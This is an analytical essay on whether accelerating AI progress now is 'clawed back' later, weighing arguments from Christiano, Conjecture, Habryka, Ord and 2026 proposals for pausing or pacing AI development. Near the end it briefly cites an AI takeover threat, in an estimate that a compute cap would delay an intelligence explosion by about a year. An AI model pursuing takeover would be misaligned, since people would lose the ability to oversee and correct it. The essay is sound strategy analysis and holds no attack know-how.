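The argument starts from the possibility that companies neglected agents. In 2023, they were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they were spending only millions on agents, a little more money for agents could make AI much more capable. AI researchers call this an *overhang*, a gap between what AI systems do now and what they could do with little extra work.

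Christiano expects that as AI becomes more valuable, investment will rise and quickly fund the easy improvements. Making those improvements today leaves fewer for later, so later progress is slower than it would have been.

Progress also depends on things that take time regardless of what anyone discovers. Companies have to raise money, train staff, build products and buy chips. Better AI can speed these up, but Christiano thinks a year's advance in AI brings them forward by less than a year. For example, if AI companies bought every available chip today, they could train bigger models next year. They would then have to wait for manufacturers to make more chips before the next jump, and they would need new factories for the one after that.

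He illustrates this with an imagined history, which clarifies his claim but is not evidence for it. If someone had built GPT-3 in 2010 instead of 2020, he thinks AI might have reached its early-2023 level in about 2018. Progress would then have been slower, because researchers would already have made the easy improvements and would already be paying for large training runs. The ten-year lead would have shrunk to five years, again a loss of half.

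Christiano's "wild guess" was that his work on human feedback and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that time and brought powerful AI forward by only a few days. Three-tenths of a percent of three years is about three days, so this guess doesn't rely on clawback.

### Growing effort accounts for most of it

In a fixed pool of equal ideas, an early lead shrinks only if research effort grows. The table shows how much growing effort shrinks the lead by the time the field reaches a given milestone. The last column assumes that effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed for AI research.

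| Time until the milestone | Effort doubles every year | Effort triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 29% | 42% |
| 1 year | 50% | 67% |
| 2 years | 75% | 89% |
| 5 years | 97% | 99.6% |

Christiano's estimate of half a day fits a milestone that is one doubling of effort away. It looks too low for a more distant milestone, but the table assumes that effort grows on a fixed timetable. If investors instead decide how much to spend based on how good AI is, a field that is ahead also gets its money sooner. If effort depends only on how good AI is, there is no clawback, however fast effort grows. The half-day estimate is therefore partly a judgement about what investors respond to.

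Outside limits can have the same effect as growing effort, as when more compute opens each new batch of ideas on a fixed date.

Depletion alone produces clawback only when some ideas are easier to find than others. In the earlier pool of ten easy and ten hard ideas, the lead from finding an easy idea early is almost entirely clawed back by the final date, but the lead from finding a hard idea early grows. Anyone arguing from depletion therefore needs evidence that others were about to find the idea.

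### Why the average must be zero

Christiano adds that clawback must average zero over all forms of progress. If everything that drives AI, including budgets, chip factories and training courses, were a day further along, powerful AI would arrive exactly one day sooner. Some kinds of progress must therefore have negative clawback, meaning that the lead they create grows. He thinks clawback is probably positive for all improvements in software and well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of compute.

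The fixed pool shows how this works. Suppose again that effort doubles every year.

| What moves forward by one day | Lead at the start | Lead a year later |
|---|---|---|
| The field's discoveries | 1 day | half a day |
| The timetable on which effort grows | none | half a day |
| Both | 1 day | 1 day |

Moving the timetable forward has no effect at first, but after a year it supplies the half-day that the discoveries have lost.

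The average lead also stays about the same when the pool mixes easy and hard ideas. In the mixed pool, the next discovery is an easy idea ten times out of eleven and a hard one otherwise. An easy idea's lead nearly vanishes by the final date, whereas a hard idea's grows from a month to a year. The average lead at the end is therefore about one-eleventh of a year, or roughly a month.

### Do small early gains compound?

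The AI safety company Conjecture argued the opposite in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It said that progress looks exponential until a line of research runs out, so a small gain early on has large effects later. Its graph shows two rising curves, one slightly above the other at first. The higher curve reaches the line marking the first "lethal" AI much sooner.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in the discussion under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that the "small" gain on the graph equaled a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. Shah argued that if progress is exponential, an advance shortens the wait by the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress, with no extra effect from compounding.

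Suppose AI's level is 100, doubles every year and becomes dangerous at 1,600, which is four years away. An early idea raises the level by 10 percent, to 110. After four years, AI stands at 1,760 instead of 1,600, so the gap has grown from 10 to 160. But at this rate of growth, AI gains 10 percent every 50 days, so the idea makes it reach 1,600 only 50 days sooner.

Conjecture replied with an example about money. If a discovery attracts $2 billion of investment that compounds at 20 percent a year, it adds about $12.4 billion after ten years. But if total investment started at $100 billion and grew at the same rate, it would reach about $619 billion by then without the discovery. The extra money still puts the field about 40 days ahead, as it did at the start.

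Another commenter suggested that Conjecture's claim might hold if growth were faster than exponential. But if the speed of progress depends only on the field's current level, the claim would still fail, because an early advance would make the field follow the same path a fixed time sooner.

Conjecture also makes an argument that doesn't depend on compounding. It thinks AI could have developed along other lines, such as small models that each solve part of a problem, but that GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew everyone towards large general models. If so, an early advance can determine which pool of ideas people search. This is a serious objection to an idea that sets a direction for research, but a weaker one to the safety team's method, which improves models that companies are already building.

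The two sides also disagree about the history of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture says the idea took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, and that the delay slowed progress drastically. Christiano says that several people found it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that it caught on when models became good enough to use it. Both could be right about the dates, but if Christiano is right about why it caught on, publicising it earlier would have made little difference.

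### ChatGPT and the money it attracted

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected that training on human feedback had attracted investment. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release in November 2022. Habryka considered human feedback almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as investing about $10 billion in AI research, and attributed most of that effect to human feedback.

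Christiano thought that the free, convenient chat interface mattered much more, and that the underlying model had also improved. He argued that people had not noticed how good language models had become, and that they would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. Habryka replied that without human feedback it would have been much harder to stop a chatbot from saying things that embarrassed its maker. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023, seemed to support this, but only if outsiders guessed correctly that Microsoft trained it without human feedback.

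Their estimates were closer than their arguments suggested. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2 to 5 percent of it. Christiano was willing to accept that figure. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks. Habryka expected the new money to go more directly into building general AI than most AI investment does, and he also worried about a race between Google and Microsoft.

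In terms of the fixed-pool model, Habryka objects that ChatGPT made effort on AI increase sooner, as well as adding to the field's discoveries. If an advance attracts more money than AI would normally attract at its new level, the lead created by the advance can grow instead of shrinking.

Christiano answers that investment has its own limits. A company that spends $10 billion on a training run will find it harder to increase that tenfold than a company that spends $1 billion would. Early spending therefore leaves less room for spending to grow later. This is plausible for a single company's budget, but it doesn't establish how soon the limit would begin to slow AI down.

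### What happened after large advances

A comment on Conjecture's post describes relevant data from unpublished work at AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. The comment also considers three models of technological progress.

| How progress happens | After an unusually large advance | Clawback |
|---|---|---|
| Technology follows a trend that depends only on the date | progress slows until the trend catches up | full |
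| Advances of random size arrive at random times and add up | progress continues at its usual rate | none |
| Researchers draw advances from a limited population without putting any back | progress may slow, depending on the search | depends on effort and difficulty |

The third model is a fixed pool of ideas. The commenter thought this model was closest to the truth, but the group did not examine it because the technologies in the group's data weren't slowing down.

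One sentence in the comment seems to state the result backwards, but the comment's conclusion is clearly that a large advance had no apparent effect on the percentage rate of later progress. This favours the second model and counts against Christiano's argument.

The comment acknowledges that this is weak evidence. The data set was small and probably incomplete, and the group did no rigorous statistical analysis. Easy ideas could also have been running out without slowing progress, if large advances attracted enough extra researchers to compensate. Most of the trends were close to exponential, so they provide little evidence about how a field behaves as it approaches its ceiling.

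AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* applies the first two models to a pause in large training runs. When the pause ends, an AI company might quickly catch up with where it would have been, or it might resume at its old pace and stay behind. The essay predicts an outcome between these two. Companies learn from each run how to do the next, and better AI brings them revenue, staff and data, so a company that has paused will struggle to catch up fully. These feedback loops also weaken the case for clawback after an acceleration, because a company that gets ahead benefits from them sooner.

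### How much more must later time be worth?

Speeding up AI could still be worthwhile if it takes a year from the present and gives back part of a year when time is more valuable. Suppose a year near the arrival of dangerous AI is worth v times as much as a year now, and the clawback is c. An acceleration of one year costs one present year and gives back c later years, so the net effect is

cv − 1.

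It breaks even when c is 1/v.

| Value of a later year, in present years | Clawback needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 67% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 10 | 10% |

Christiano guessed that later time was worth about twice as much, so with a clawback of 0.5, his own figures imply that the time gained later exactly offsets the time lost now. He expects researchers to learn much more once they can study failures in systems like the ones that worry them, and governments to respond more strongly once they can see what AI can do. He thought that most safety research in 2023 was at most a tenth as valuable as research done closer to a catastrophe, though he put the average difference lower. Even so, he concluded in February 2023 that faster progress was probably harmful on balance, though he thought it had been beneficial until around GPT-3.

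The formula makes the argument look stronger than it is, because it assumes that all the returned time comes when time is most valuable. Suppose effort doubles every year, dangerous AI is five years away and an early idea gives a lead of 100 days. The field gives back 50 of those days in the first year and 25 in the second, but only about three in the fifth. If a day in the final year is worth ten present days and every earlier day is worth one, the returned time is worth 125 present days. The formula would give 969. If a final-year day is worth only two present days, the returned time is worth 100 present days, which only just offsets the original lead, even though the field gives back 97 percent of it.

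The growing use of AI in research complicates this further. If AI systems do much of the safety research in the final years, each day in that period is worth more for safety. But they also do much of the work that makes AI more capable, which makes a lost day harder to regain.

A commenter on Conjecture's post estimates how much this should affect a safety researcher's choice of project. The commenter assumes that safety researchers make up 1 to 10 percent of AI researchers, that they advance capabilities 10 percent as much as they would if they tried to, and that losing a month is ten times as bad as speeding up safety research by a month is good. Multiplying these figures gives a harm equal to 1 to 10 percent of the value of safety research. The commenter notes that many safety researchers would put the second figure at 100 percent, which would raise the harm to 10 to 100 percent, enough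 to rule out some projects.

### When the dangerous level is below the ceiling

Finding an idea early can bring danger closer even if it doesn't change where progress levels off. In the pool of 20 equal ideas, suppose AI becomes dangerous once researchers have found ten. The early idea moves that date from 2.7 years away to 2.5, even though the field still ends at 20 ideas.

The clawback that matters is therefore how much of the lead is lost by the time AI reaches the dangerous level. In the pool of ten easy and ten hard ideas, finding an easy idea at the start gives a lead that shrinks as follows.

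| When AI becomes dangerous | Lead by then | Clawback |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 29 days | 12% |
| After 5 years | under 4 days | 89% |
| At the last discovery | 3 minutes | nearly 100% |

The early idea could do harm even if it left the final date unchanged. If AI reached a dangerous level after one year, people would have lost almost a month to prepare. Nobody knows what level is dangerous. Conjecture compares each advance in AI to rolling a die that becomes more heavily weighted towards catastrophe as AI improves. If that is right, even a temporary rise in AI's level adds risk, because people roll the worse die sooner.

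An early idea can also lead to a danger that would otherwise never have arrived. Suppose AI becomes dangerous only when researchers have found all 20 equal ideas, and funding ends after ten years. The early idea raises the chance that they find all 20 in time from 18 percent to 20 percent.

### When the end date moves too

The philosopher Toby Ord studies a broader version of this problem in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. In his framework, an "advancement" makes civilisation reach every later stage slightly sooner. Whether this is good depends on how it affects the date when humanity ends.

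If humanity's end date stays fixed, as it might if the end came from an asteroid or the death of the sun, advancing progress by one year replaces a year at today's quality of life with one at the final quality. If the end also comes a year earlier, as it would if a technology caused extinction soon after its invention, people lose a year at today's quality and get nothing in return. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) compares this second case to skipping an early track on an album that gets better as it goes on. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

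Ord also considers a temporary advancement, after which civilisation returns to its original path. This case most closely matches an idea that arrives early but leaves the plateau's date unchanged. The gain is the value of a year at the time the effect ends, minus the value of a year now.

These cases fit the same formula as Christiano's argument. In the table, a year now is worth 1 and a year at the end is worth 3.

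| Effect of a one-year advancement | Clawback | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| The end date stays the same | 100% | +2 |
| The end comes half a year sooner | 50% | +0.5 |
| The end comes a year sooner | 0% | −1 |

Ord, however, values a year by how good it is to live through, while Christiano values it by how useful it is for reducing risk. That difference can outweigh everything in the table. Ord calculates that, for a species with a million years ahead of it, advancing progress by a year is about as valuable as raising the chance of surviving the near future by one in a million. Even a tiny effect on how well people prepare for dangerous AI could therefore matter more than getting AI's benefits a year early.

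Ord does not conclude that progress is bad. In his essay for Forethought, he leaves open which kind of ending is more likely and suggests advancing the kinds of progress that reduce risk ahead of others. In the chapter, he also warns that an apparent permanent speed-up is often only an advancement, because somebody else would have produced the same thing later. Farming, for instance, arose independently in at least five parts of the world.

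### The argument in 2026

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, revives the idea that time is worth more later. He considers only people alive today, many of whom will die of age or illness if AI does not lead to better medicine. In his model, safety improves at a moderate rate until systems with human-level general intelligence exist. Progress on safety is then very rapid for weeks or months, because researchers can study the real system, and remains fast for about another year. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using the system widely.

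Christiano expects progress to slow later without anyone intervening, because researchers will have already used up the easy improvements. This would recover some of the time lost by speeding up now. In Bostrom's plan, that time is recovered only if someone pauses. If AI companies speed up and then compete too fiercely to stop, they will have lost the early time for nothing. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

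In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research as soon as possible. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level requires many years of slower progress, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. If Lifland is right, even a productive pause at the end would be too short.

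Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's concern that if pretraining, the main stage of training a language model, were limited, companies could put more effort into reinforcement learning and use the extra time to find better training methods. Once the limit ended, they could apply those methods at full scale and recover some of the lost time. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to stop AI development and then resume in a worse position, and prefers to adjust the speed as conditions change.

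A limit on research itself would leave companies with fewer unused ideas. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would need to use that time to agree on something more lasting.

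For countries, it matters which kind of lead lasts through a slowdown. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, and that being a few months ahead in research matters less. This fits Christiano's guess that leads in software shrink while leads in compute grow. If both are right, a country with more compute can give up some of its lead in ideas and lose relatively little.
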